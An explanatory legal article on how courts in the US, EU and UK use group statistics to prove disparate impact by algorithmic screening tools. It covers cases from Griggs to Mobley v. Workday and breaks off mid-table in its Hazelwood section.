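# Statistical proof of disparate impact in algorithmic decisions: what courts and regulators accept as evidence

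## How group statistics can prove discrimination without proof of intent

An applicant whom a scoring system rejects for a job, a loan or a tenancy usually learns only the result. She may suspect that the system works against women or people of her ethnic origin, but her own rejection cannot show whether she is right, because a weak application could also explain the low score. Lawyers knew of this difficulty long before software made decisions. Ringelheim (2019) notes in *The Burden of Proof in Anti-discrimination Proceedings* that discrimination often leaves no material trace, and that the discriminator tends to hold any documents that would reveal it.

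A rejected applicant has a better chance of finding out how the system has treated everybody than of proving that anyone intended to discriminate. Several thousand decisions, sorted by sex or race, will show whether there is a pattern, which a single rejection cannot do. Anti-discrimination law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom lets claimants build a case on such figures because it forbids some practices for their effects, whatever the motive.

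### Treatment and impact

Disparate treatment, which European and British lawyers call direct discrimination, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability. Disparate impact, called indirect discrimination in the EU and UK, means using a rule or practice that appears neutral but disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. A bank commits disparate treatment if it marks applicants down for being women. If it instead marks down everyone with a gap in employment, and more women than men have such gaps, the rule may have a disparate impact on women. *Indirect discrimination under Directives 2000/43 and 2000/78* (Tobler, 2022), a study for the European Commission, describes such measures as acceptable in the abstract but problematic in their concrete effect.

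A neutrally worded rule can still be disparate treatment. British judges have held that a criterion that corresponds exactly with a protected characteristic is a proxy for it. For example, they treated the use of state retirement age, at a time when it differed for men and women, as direct discrimination on grounds of sex.

Disparate treatment and disparate impact require different proof. In a disparate-treatment case, the claimant must link her bad outcome to a protected characteristic. US courts look for a discriminatory motive, while UK courts don't require hostility, but the characteristic must have been the reason for the treatment. Ringelheim explains that if an employer has hired almost nobody of the claimant's ethnic origin over many years, that record can corroborate her other evidence. In a disparate-impact case, statistics alone can be enough to prove the first step.

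### Selection rates and the impact ratio

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group. Suppose an employer's software screens 800 applicants and passes some of them on to interview:

| Group | Applicants | Passed to interview | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
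| Men | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 84 | 28% | 0.70 |

The women's impact ratio is 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70, so a woman's chance of an interview was 70% of a man's. At the men's rate, 120 women would have been given interviews instead of 84, a shortfall of 36. The ratio is below 0.8, the level under which the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, points to adverse impact. The disparity looks smaller when measured by rejections. The software rejected 72% of women and 60% of men, so women were only 1.2 times as likely to be rejected. Both calculations are correct, so interpreting a ratio requires knowing which rates it compares. The ratio also depends on the reference population, the group of people whose outcomes are compared, which here is the 800 applicants.

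### Griggs and the American three steps

The founding case is the US Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Duke Power ran a generating station at Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other departments. When it ended that policy, it required a high school diploma for transfer out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act took effect, it also began requiring new employees to pass two aptitude tests to work in any department except Labor. The company set the pass marks near the national median for high school graduates, so the tests would have screened out about half of all graduates.

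Thirteen of the Black employees sued. The Court of Appeals found that the company had adopted the requirements without any racial purpose and had applied them alike to Black and white workers, so it upheld them. The Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Burger wrote that good intent "does not redeem" procedures that act as headwinds against a minority and are unrelated to measuring ability to do the job.

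The figures behind this holding were rough, and none described Duke Power's own applicants or staff. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 12% of Black men, an impact ratio of 0.35. For the tests, the Court used numbers from a different case before the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination. In that case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a battery that included Duke Power's two tests, a ratio of 0.10. The rough figures did little harm because the Court of Appeals had already accepted that white candidates did far better on the requirements, the gaps were enormous, and the justices knew that they came from the inferior segregated schools Black pupils in the state had long attended. A court would probably be less willing to accept such rough figures from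 a claimant with a ratio of 0.75.

Because of the figures, the company had to show that each requirement had a manifest relationship to the work, and it lost because it could not do so. It had adopted both requirements without serious study, and a vice president testified that they would generally improve the quality of the workforce. Employees without diplomas who were hired before the rule continued to do the same jobs satisfactorily and win promotions. The justices added that the Act does not guarantee anyone a job or require employers to prefer less qualified people.

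In 1991, Congress added a three-step version of this structure to *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (1964), at 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k).

The claimant must first demonstrate that the employer uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If she challenges several practices, she must demonstrate this for each one, unless she convinces the court that the elements of the decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis". The court may then analyse the whole process as one practice. At this stage she must establish a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to require an answer from the employer. Without it she loses, however poor the employer's reasons are.

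Once the plaintiff has made her initial case, the burden of proof moves to the employer, which must demonstrate that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity. If its evidence falls short, it loses on that point. The employer need not defend the practice as necessary if it demonstrates that the practice does not cause the disparity.

An employer that proves necessity can still lose if the claimant proves that there is a less discriminatory alternative and the employer refuses to adopt it. The alternative must serve the employer's purpose with less disadvantage to the group. In the example of the 800 applicants, the claimant would first prove the ratio of 0.70 and link it to the software. The employer might respond with evidence that the scores predict job performance. The claimant might then show that removing one of the software's inputs raises the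 women's ratio to 0.90 and leaves its predictions just as accurate. She would win if the employer kept using the old version anyway.

Title VII limits how a disparity can be remedied, and so which alternatives are useful. An employer may not adjust test scores by race or sex, or set different pass marks for different groups, so it cannot add points to the women's results. Title VII also does not require an employer to favour a group because its workforce fails to mirror the local population.

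Since 2025, US federal agencies have withdrawn from enforcing disparate-impact law. Courts still apply it in private lawsuits, and several states have their own rules. For example, the *Texas Labor Code* repeats the federal provision on inseparable practices almost word for word (FindLaw text, last updated January 2024).

### The European two steps

EU and UK law addresses much the same questions in two steps. Under the EU's equality directives, which member states had to implement in national law, the claimant establishes "facts from which it may be presumed" that discrimination has occurred, and the defendant must then prove that it has not. Section 136 of the UK's Equality Act 2010 has the same effect. If the facts would allow a court to find discrimination without another explanation, the court must do so unless the defendant shows that it did not discriminate. The official notes to the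 *Equality Act 2010* (2010) confirm that the burden starts with the claimant. A litigant named Efobi later argued that the 2010 wording had relieved claimants of that burden, but the UK Supreme Court rejected the argument, as Local Government Lawyer reports in *Discrimination claims the burden of proof*.

To meet the initial burden, the claimant must prove her underlying facts on the balance of probabilities, which means the court must accept that her figures are more likely right than wrong. The inference from those facts to discrimination can be weaker. Ringelheim cites an Irish Labour Court ruling that discrimination need not be the only or even the most likely explanation of the facts, provided one could reasonably infer it from them.

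Section 19 of the *Equality Act 2010* defines indirect discrimination. It covers any "provision, criterion or practice" that a defendant applies, or would apply, to people both inside and outside the claimant's group. The practice must put the group, or be such that it would put the group, at a particular disadvantage, and it must put the claimant herself at that disadvantage. A woman who passed the screening could not complain of it, whatever the ratio between the groups' pass rates. Since January 2024, a neighbouring section has also let people outside the protected group sue if they suffer substantively the same disadvantage alongside the group.

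A defendant can respond by attacking the presumption, for example by showing that the practice does not disadvantage the group after all. Or it can justify the practice. EU law requires a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary; the UK formula is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. In Tobler's account of the EU test, a measure is necessary only if no other measure with a smaller disparate effect, or none, would do the job. This puts the less discriminatory alternative in a different place from the American scheme:

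| Point to prove | United States (Title VII) | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| The practice disadvantages the group | Claimant | Claimant, by facts that support a presumption |
| The practice is justified | Defendant | Defendant |
| No less discriminatory alternative would do | Claimant must show that one exists | Defendant, as part of showing that its means are necessary |

The last row is, in theory, a real advantage for someone challenging an opaque scoring system, because she can hardly design a better version of a model she has never seen. Its practical value is less certain, since Ringelheim also reports that national judges continue to misunderstand the burden-of-proof rules and that proving discrimination remains a serious obstacle across the member states.

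### How European courts came to accept statistics

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, first accepted statistical evidence of discrimination in cases on equal pay. In *Danfoss* (1989), it accepted that national rules of proof had to be adjusted if the right to equal pay was to have any effect. *Enderby* (1993) concerned two jobs of equal value, one done almost exclusively by women and the other mostly by men. The court held that if significant statistics showed an appreciable difference in pay between the two jobs, the employer had to give objective reasons for it. National courts had to check that the figures covered enough people and did not reflect chance or a short-term phenomenon.

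The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court in Strasbourg that applies the European Convention on Human Rights, was at first more reluctant to rely on statistics. In 2001 it said that statistics could not in themselves disclose a discriminatory practice. Within a few years it relied on them heavily in sex discrimination cases. Its Grand Chamber then set out a general rule on statistical evidence in *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007).

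Eighteen Roma applicants complained that the authorities in Ostrava had placed them in special schools, which the law intended for children with mental deficiencies and which taught a much simpler curriculum. The law on placements did not mention ethnicity, and each decision rested on a psychological test and a parent's signature. The applicants therefore had no discriminatory rule to cite and relied on statistics instead. According to questionnaires completed by the head teachers of 8 special schools and 69 primary schools, Roma made up 56% of the pupils in the special schools (762 of 1,360) but only 2.26% of the 33,372 pupils in the primary schools.

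Those percentages describe the make-up of the schools, but they can be used to work out a child's risk of being placed in a special school. If 2.26% of primary pupils were Roma, about 754 Roma children attended primary schools. Another 762 attended special schools, which is 50.3% of Ostrava's roughly 1,516 Roma pupils. Among non-Roma pupils, 598 out of some 33,200, or 1.8%, attended special schools. The judgment put a Roma child's likelihood of placement at 27 times that of a non-Roma child.

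The Czech government objected that the numbers reflected only the head teachers' subjective opinions and that no official record of pupils' ethnicity existed. The Court conceded that the statistics might not be entirely reliable. But the government had produced no others, and in its own reports to an international monitoring body it had put the Roma share of pupils in some special schools at 80% to 90%. The exact percentage could stay uncertain when every source showed the same pattern. The Court held that statistics found "reliable and significant" on critical examination are enough for a prima facie case, and that the burden of proof then shifts to the state. It reasoned that applicants would otherwise find indirect discrimination extremely difficult to prove.

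The court then rejected the government's justification. The authorities had acknowledged that the tests were designed for the majority population and that Roma children of average or above-average intellect often ended up in special schools. The parents had signed pre-completed forms that did not explain the alternatives. Because the disparity was 27 to 1, only enormous errors in the head teachers' answers could have changed the outcome. *D.H.* is therefore good authority for using imperfect figures, but it gives little guidance on how precise they must be when the gap is small.

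European claimants can also make their case without statistics, as the Court said in *D.H.* itself. EU law allows this because the definition of indirect discrimination changed. The 1997 directive on sex discrimination defined it statistically, as a practice that disadvantages "a substantially higher proportion" of one sex. The 2000 directives instead refer to a practice that "would put" a group at a particular disadvantage, so a claimant can rely on the nature of the practice and on common knowledge. Irish tribunals have accepted on this basis that requiring competence in English disadvantages people with another native language, and that requiring full-time work disadvantages women more than men. In a 2015 case about school admissions, however, the Irish Supreme Court in effect insisted on statistics, a ruling that Ringelheim considers incompatible with EU law.

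### What a black box changes

The workers at Duke Power knew that the diploma requirement held them back. They could trace its effect to segregated schooling and show that people without diplomas did the work perfectly well. Claimants can't argue this way against a black box, a decision system whose reasons the claimant and sometimes even the operator cannot inspect, because there is no stated reason to rebut. They usually can't rely on common knowledge about a criterion's effects either, because nobody can identify the criterion.

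Outcomes can still be counted, however, and the women's ratio in the earlier example would be 0.70 whether the software was a checklist or a neural network. The UK Supreme Court has decided a similar case about an ordinary staff exam. In *Essop & Ors v UK Border Agency* (2017), which Employment Cases Update reproduces, the Home Office required staff to pass a Core Skills Assessment before they could seek promotion to certain grades. A report it commissioned from occupational psychologists found that the pass rate of Black and minority ethnic candidates was 40.3% of the white rate, an impact ratio of about 0.40. The pass rate of candidates aged 35 or over was 37.4% of the rate for younger candidates. The likelihood of either gap arising by chance was 0.1%, but no one knew why the gaps existed.

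The Home Office argued that the claimants had to prove why the test disadvantaged their group, and the Court of Appeal agreed. That requirement would have made it almost impossible to challenge an unexplained score. Lady Hale, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, found that none of the successive British and European definitions of indirect discrimination expressly required such an explanation. The claimants had to show that the practice caused the disadvantage, both to the group and to themselves, but not how it did so. The UKSC Blog (2017) notes that their claims could succeed even though some older and minority candidates had passed, because a smaller proportion of them passed than of other candidates. The Home Office could still try to justify the test.

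The claimants in *Essop* were lucky that their employer had commissioned the figures. Such figures require a record of who applied, who succeeded and which group each person belonged to. A rejected applicant has none of this information. The company that rejected her may have the first two items but may never have collected the third, and it may decline to share any of it. European courts have sometimes been willing to draw conclusions from such a refusal.

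## Identifying the practice and showing that it causes the difference

Suppose the rejected applicant does obtain figures showing that women make up 15% of the employer's engineers. She still has no prima facie case, because the screening software may not have caused the disparity. Few women may have applied, many may have withdrawn, or the recruiters may have preferred men. US, EU and UK courts all expect her to name the practice she blames and link the disadvantage to it before they ask the employer to justify the practice.

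### Why an imbalance alone is not enough

The American rule comes from *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a Supreme Court case about salmon canneries in Alaska. The companies filled the unskilled jobs on the cannery lines mostly with Filipino and Alaska Native workers, and the better-paid jobs mostly with white workers. The cannery workers blamed several practices, including nepotism, a preference for rehiring former staff, separate hiring channels and a lack of objective criteria. The Court held, five to four, that the imbalance did not establish a prima facie case, partly because the workers had compared the wrong groups. The workers also had to show that "a specific or particular employment practice" had created the disparity, and to show this for each practice they challenged.

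The majority did not want to hold employers liable for every innocent cause of an imbalance, because it thought this would push them towards quotas. Justice Stevens, dissenting, agreed that the causal link must have substance, but he would not have required the practice to be the only or main cause.

In 1991, Congress reversed other parts of *Wards Cove* but kept the requirement to name a practice, with an exception for decision processes whose elements can't be separated. It did not amend the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects workers aged 40 and over, in the same way. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court held that *Wards Cove* still governs age claims. It rejected a claim by older police officers who challenged a pay plan in general without identifying any test, requirement or practice within it that hurt them. An older applicant who challenges a black-box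 algorithm therefore can't count on the statutory exception.

The Supreme Court restated the requirement for housing in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Dallas nonprofit alleged that the department had steered tax credits for low-income housing towards Black inner-city districts and away from white suburbs. Excluding housing for the elderly, the department had approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed units in areas where fewer than 10% of residents were white, and for 37.4% in areas that were at least 90% white. The Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, but it called for a "robust causality requirement" to protect defendants from liability for disparities they did not create. A claimant who shows a statistical disparity still loses if she cannot identify a policy of the defendant that causes it.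 The nonprofit lost on this ground in 2016, when the trial judge found that it had challenged the department's use of discretion in general.

The justices did not say how robust the causality must be, and lower courts have since disagreed about practices that act on an existing inequality. In *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (2018), a landlord in Virginia required every adult tenant to prove legal immigration status. The federal appeals court for that region accepted that the rule caused a disparate impact on Latinos, because they made up most of the state's undocumented population. A year later, the appeals court that covers Texas rejected a challenge to landlords who refused tenants with housing vouchers, most of whom were Black. It reasoned that the landlords' refusal was not the reason most voucher holders were Black.

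This disagreement matters for software because a model that marks down employment gaps or certain postcodes also acts on inequalities that its maker did not create. The workers in *Griggs* would have lost under a literal reading of the Texas reasoning, because Duke Power had not caused the gap in high school diplomas. The Virginia reasoning is easier to reconcile with *Griggs*. The Justice Department has since favoured a stricter causation test.

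### What counts as the practice in an automated system

An automated hiring process usually has several steps, and the result of a case can depend on which step the claimant identifies as the practice. In the earlier example of 500 men and 300 women, the process might have had three steps. First, a question on the form removes anyone who has been out of work for a year. A model then scores the remaining applicants and drops those who score below 60. Finally, a recruiter chooses whom to interview from those who are left.

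| Step | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment-gap question | 450 of 500 (90%) | 225 of 300 (75%) | 0.83 |
| Model score of 60 or more | 250 of 450 (55.6%) | 105 of 225 (46.7%) | 0.84 |
| Recruiter's choice | 200 of 250 (80%) | 84 of 105 (80%) | 1.00 |
| Whole process | 200 of 500 (40%) | 84 of 300 (28%) | 0.70 |

Multiplying the selection-rate ratios of the three steps (0.83 × 0.84 × 1.00) gives about 0.70 for the whole process. That is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, although no single step is. An employer would want the court to look at each step separately, and under Title VII it would probably succeed here, because its logs record who dropped out at each step. Without those logs, the claimant would have a better argument for treating the pipeline as one practice.

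Individual elements are much harder to separate inside a model, which may combine hundreds of inputs and weight one according to the values of others. When Congress passed the 1991 amendments, it named one memorandum as the only legislative history courts could use on this point. The memorandum says that courts may treat functionally integrated parts of one test as one practice, such as height and weight requirements that together measure strength. A model that turns many inputs into one score looks like a good candidate for the same treatment.

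European law makes this step easier. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, argues that the use of an algorithm can itself be the "provision, criterion or practice". In her example, a model scores applicants for suitability and has learned from earlier successful applicants to favour people who speak slowly, use active verbs and play certain sports. A rejected woman could challenge the use of the model without discovering any of those preferences.

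Naming the practice so broadly lets the employer defend the model at the next stage by pointing to its overall accuracy. Kelly-Lyth reports legal scholar Philipp Hacker's view that an employer need not explain the factors behind a score if the model predicts well. She replies that courts could demand an explanation, since a model may only be predicting whom biased managers will promote.

A claimant who can identify the single input responsible for a disparity has a stronger case, and can propose removing that input as an obvious alternative. But she needs access to the model to identify it, and removing it may achieve little. If an employer deletes the year of graduation, for example, a model can still estimate an applicant's age from the length of her career.

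In *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2010), the city had tested more than 26,000 applicants for firefighter jobs. The pass mark was 65, but the city advanced only those who scored 89 or more. The Supreme Court accepted the exclusion of passing applicants who scored below 89 as an employment practice, which claimants could challenge each time the city used the cut-off to choose recruits.

A cut-off is worth examining separately from the model because the same scores can produce very different ratios of women's to men's pass rates, depending on where the cut-off is set. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the women's average is 0.22 standard deviations lower (the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). A cut-off that passes 90% of men will pass about 86% of women, a ratio of 0.95. If the employer raises it until only 10% of men pass, about 6.7%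 of women will pass, and the ratio drops to 0.67.

Some systems rank applicants without rejecting any. The claimant then has to prove both that the software ranks her group lower and that recruiters rarely look far down the list. Data from the model alone can't establish the second point, because it concerns how recruiters behave.

### A balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory stage

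Sometimes the reverse of the pattern in the table occurs, and a disparity at one step disappears by the end. The US Supreme Court dealt with this in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut required candidates for permanent promotion to welfare supervisor to pass a written test before it would consider anything else about them. Of 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54.2%), as did 206 of 259 white candidates (79.5%), an impact ratio of 0.68. Four Black employees who had failed the test sued. About a month before the trial, the state promoted 11 Black and 35 white candidates. That was 22.9% of the Black candidates who had taken the test and 13.5% of the white ones, so the promotion rate for Black candidates was 1.7 times the rate for white candidates.

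The state argued that this "bottom line" defeated the claim. The Court disagreed, five to four. Justice Brennan reasoned that Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete, and that promoting other Black candidates did not help those the test had already excluded. Justice Powell objected in dissent that the claimants relied on group figures to prove the disparity, then insisted on individual rights when the group figures favored the employer. He also feared that employers would respond by giving up tests or hiring by quota.

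The majority's answer suits automated screening, although Powell had identified a real tension. If software wrongly discards many older applicants, recruiters who later favour the few who remain do nothing for the others, whom they never see. *Teal* applies less directly when a score is only advisory, because the Court was dealing with a pass-fail barrier and a recruiter can disregard a low score.

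### Causation without an explanation

None of the justices in *Teal* needed to know why Black candidates had done worse on the test. In *Essop* (2017), which concerned unexplained gaps in pass rates on the Home Office's promotion exam, the UK Supreme Court said explicitly that claimants do not have to prove the reason for such a gap.

Lady Hale reasoned that indirect discrimination requires a causal link between the practice and the disadvantage, not between the protected characteristic and the treatment, because this part of the law is meant to find barriers that people may not have anticipated or even noticed. She observed that the reasons a group finds a practice harder to satisfy vary widely and may be biological, social or the result of another practice of the same employer. These reasons need not be unlawful or within the employer's control.

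In a case that the court heard together with *Essop*, the Prison Service paid its chaplains more the longer they had served, but it had employed only Christian chaplains on salaries until 2002. Mr Naeem, a Muslim chaplain, could show that the pay scale disadvantaged Muslims even though the disadvantage came from past recruitment. He lost only because the tribunal had found the scale justified. The Texas appeals court might well have rejected his claim before considering justification, because it objected to holding defendants liable for inequalities they did not create.

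The Home Office worried that people who had failed for unrelated reasons would benefit from the group's figures. The court responded by letting an employer prove that a particular claimant had failed because, for instance, he had not prepared or had arrived late.

This approach works well for an opaque model. A claimant would need to show that the employer used the score, that her group scored worse and that she scored badly herself. She would not need the model's code or an expert's theory of what it had learned. But in *Essop*, everyone knew who had sat the exam, and failing it automatically barred a candidate from promotion. An outside applicant may not know whether hiring software scored her, or whether the recruiter paid attention to the score.

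### Deliveroo in Bologna, where everyone knew the rule

Causation is much easier to prove when the rule is visible, as an Italian ruling shows. The food delivery company Deliveroo let riders book work sessions in advance, and an algorithm gave each rider a reputational score that decided who could book first. A rider who cancelled with less than 24 hours' notice lost points, whatever the reason. A trade union challenged this system in the Tribunal of Bologna. According to Santagata de Castro's *Antidiscrimination Law in the Italian Courts*, the tribunal ruled on 31 December 2020 that the system indirectly discriminated against riders who joined strikes, since Italian law protects trade union activity.

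The tribunal could trace the harm from the rule itself. A rider who went on strike without cancelling in time lost points, fell out of the priority group and had less chance of booking work. The algorithm treated this rider the same as one who had stayed away for a trivial reason. The judge considered riders who were ill or caring for a sick child to be in the same position as strikers. Deliveroo argued that its system was legitimate because the riders were self-employed, but the tribunal did not accept that this justified ignoring the reasons for an absence.

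The practice in this case was the late-cancellation rule, a small part of Deliveroo's scoring system. The union did not need to challenge the rest of the system, and it could show how the rule affected strikers without a sample of riders' scores. If the union had known only that its active members scored worse than other riders, it would have needed figures, and Deliveroo could have offered other explanations for the gap.

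Scholars still disagree about whether discrimination through an algorithmic score is direct or indirect. Some treat the score, or the criteria behind it, as a neutral practice, which makes the discrimination indirect. Santagata de Castro finds strong arguments for calling it direct discrimination, which an employer can justify only in narrow circumstances. He stresses that direct discrimination requires no intent and can include unconscious bias.

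### Mobley v. Workday

Nobody outside Workday knows its scoring rules as well as the company does, and a case against it has been in US federal court since February 2023. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and screen job applications, reportedly to two-thirds of the Fortune 500. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its tools and that all of them rejected him. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, and his CV names Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs call a possible signal of his race (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). They also allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing staff and so reproduces old biases, which Workday denies.

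**The vendor as agent.** Workday did not employ Mobley or refuse him a job, so he first had to show that the law covers Workday. The court rejected his argument that Workday was an "employment agency" because he had not supported the claim that it recruited candidates. It accepted that Workday could be an "agent", according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), because customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional role of rejecting and advancing candidates. The judge dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, which left the disparate impact claim.

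Judge Rita Lin returned to this reasoning in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), where she contrasted Workday's alleged role with a spreadsheet's. A spreadsheet's maker is not liable if an employer uses it to sort applicants by age and ignores the older ones. Mobley alleged that Workday's software does more than apply its customers' criteria, because it recommends some candidates and rejects others. The agency theory therefore also defines the challenged practice, since any filter that an employer chose alone falls outside the case.

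On 16 May 2025, Judge Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective of applicants aged 40 and over, which lets people with similar claims opt in and pursue them together. She applied the Ninth Circuit's three requirements for a disparate-impact case: a significant impact on a protected group, a specific practice, and a causal link between the two. At this early stage, Mobley only had to make substantial allegations that the members' claims were similar.

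In her view, he did so by identifying a unified policy, the use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants. The question of whether that system disadvantages people over 40 has the same answer for the whole collective. To belong to the collective, a person must show that Workday's AI processed their application, that the result was not a recommendation to hire, and that the result reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection. A "low" grade from Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares a CV with a job posting, could count as such a result.

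Workday objected that it makes no recommendations, but Judge Lin cited the company's own website, which advertised AI-driven "job recommendations." Workday also objected that its customers use different features. That did not defeat the collective, because the collective excluded applicants whose employers had switched the AI off. Workday's third objection was that the applicants differ in their qualifications. Judge Lin held that an applicant need not be qualified to seek an order ending the practice, since the injury is having to compete on unequal terms, which is close to Justice Brennan's reasoning in *Teal*. She acknowledged, though, that the mix of qualified and unqualified applicants might make the disparity harder to prove later.

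The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine believes this was the first preliminary certification in the country of an age-discrimination collective over AI hiring, but it also says that the bar is low and such certifications are almost routine. Two months later, the parties disputed what the unified policy included. Workday wanted to exclude applicants processed by HiredScore, a separate AI product. Judge Lin nevertheless ordered Workday to produce a list of customers that had enabled AI features, HR Dive reported.

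**The rulings of 2026.** Workday next argued that the federal age statute lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have agreed with that view, but Judge Lin rejected it on 6 March 2026, according to HR Dive (2026). She did dismiss, with permission to amend, the disability claim of a cancer survivor with asthma, because the complaint had not described how the tools discriminated on that ground. The plaintiffs then alleged that the software detects employment interruptions, medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. This plaintiff needed to describe a mechanism because she had no figures for applicants with her conditions, whereas the claimants in *Essop* could rely on pass rates.

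On 22 June, Judge Lin refused to dismiss the claims under California's employment discrimination law, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Many of the plaintiffs neither live in California nor applied for jobs there, but they alleged that Workday designs, trains and operates the screening tools from its California headquarters, which was enough at this stage. In Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the same lawyers explain that an employer's agent can be directly liable in California for its own discriminatory conduct, even if the employer would not be liable under the state's law. The asthma claim also went ahead, and Workday had not contested whether the new allegations supporting it were sufficient. The judge dismissed a new claim on behalf of Asian American applicants and struck allegations about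 Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

In early July, she denied Workday an immediate appeal on the age question. With discovery under way and the collective provisionally certified, an appeal would not "materially advance the ultimate termination of the litigation", Mealey's reported in *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). The plaintiffs must build their statistics without Workday's bias-testing data, which the court has held privileged, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

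All these rulings concern what the plaintiffs may try to prove. No court has yet found, on evidence, that Workday's tools disadvantage any group.

### When each client configures the system differently

The court must now examine evidence in the dispute over the unified policy. On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked it to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. On 10 November, Workday opposed this and moved to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out Workday's arguments. The plaintiffs challenge three features: Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday argues that two companies built these features and trained them on different data, and that each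 customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

In 2025, Judge Lin had answered an earlier version of this argument by citing a case about promotions at Costco. Costco's expert wanted to examine each region separately because some showed no sign of discrimination. The court preferred nationwide figures because the promotion practices came from top management. Judge Lin reasoned that differences between units do not defeat a claim if a common policy has a net disparate impact across all of them.

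Net figures can also work against claimants. Return to the model whose scores for one group average 0.22 standard deviations lower, and suppose that two employers use it to screen 1,000 younger and 1,000 older applicants each:

| Employer | Younger applicants who pass | Older applicants who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with a low cut-off | 900 (90%) | 856 (85.6%) | 0.95 |
| B, with a high cut-off | 100 (10%) | 67 (6.7%) | 0.67 |
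| Both together | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 923 of 2,000 (46.2%) | 0.92 |

The combined ratio of 0.92 obscures the result at employer B. If the claimants define the practice as the score, they can point to the same gap at both employers, and the choice of cut-off no longer matters. If they define it as rejection, they probably need figures for each employer, and Workday can reply that B's managers chose the high cut-off. Defining the practice as the score only works if the model scores people the same way everywhere. A tool that learns from each client's existing staff might favour older applicants at one company and younger ones at another, which would make a common practice harder to identify.

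Workday also challenges the proof of causation. It says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. If that is accurate, the gap is serious, because the age claim requires proof of both a disparity and its cause.

Workday also points, less convincingly, to the plaintiffs' declarations as a sign that the features made no difference. The declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's recruiting platform handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Most applications fail everywhere, so older applicants would report mostly rejections with or without a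 biased tool. For the same reason, Mobley's own hundred rejections prove little about his group. A useful comparison would also need younger applicants' success rates, to show whether the gap between young and old is wider where employers had switched the features on. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

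## Choosing which people to compare

Before anyone can calculate an impact ratio for the older applicants in *Mobley*, the court must decide whose results to count. It could count everyone who applied, or only people with the experience the job required. It could also include people who never applied because they expected a rejection. The group it chooses is the reference population, which British lawyers call the pool for comparison.

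The choice can decide a case. Suppose a company hires 100 engineers through screening software, and 20 of them are women:

| Reference population | Women's share | When courts tend to prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Actual applicants | 18% | Records are reliable and nothing deterred people from applying |
| Qualified applicants | 25% | The job needs a qualification that nobody is challenging |
| Engineers in the local labour market | 22% | Applicant records are missing or distorted |
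| General population | 51% | Most people could do the job, or the rule concerns a trait that applicants share with everyone else |
| The company's hires before it bought the software | 30% | Little else changed at the same time |

Women did slightly better than their share of applicants but worse than their share of qualified applicants. Both comparisons are accurate, but the company would cite the first row and a claimant would cite the second.

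A before-and-after comparison suits software because a system has a start date. If women's impact ratio was 0.97 in the year before and 0.70 in the year after, the company's location, reputation and pay can't easily explain the drop. But the comparison fails if the company also began advertising somewhere new or raised its requirements that year.

### Hazelwood and the boundaries of a labour market

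The standard American authority on choosing a comparison group is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). The federal government accused a school district in suburban St. Louis, Missouri, of systematically refusing to hire Black teachers. The claim was intentional discrimination, but courts also apply the case's reasoning about comparison groups to disparate impact. In the two school years after the law began to cover public employers, Hazelwood hired 405 teachers, of whom 15 (3.7%) were Black.

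| Compared with | Black share | Black teachers expected among 405 hires |
|---|---|---|
| Hazelwood's pupils | 2.3% | 9 |
| Teachers in St. Louis County, without the city | 5.7% | 23 |
| Teachers in the county and the city | 15.4% | 62 |

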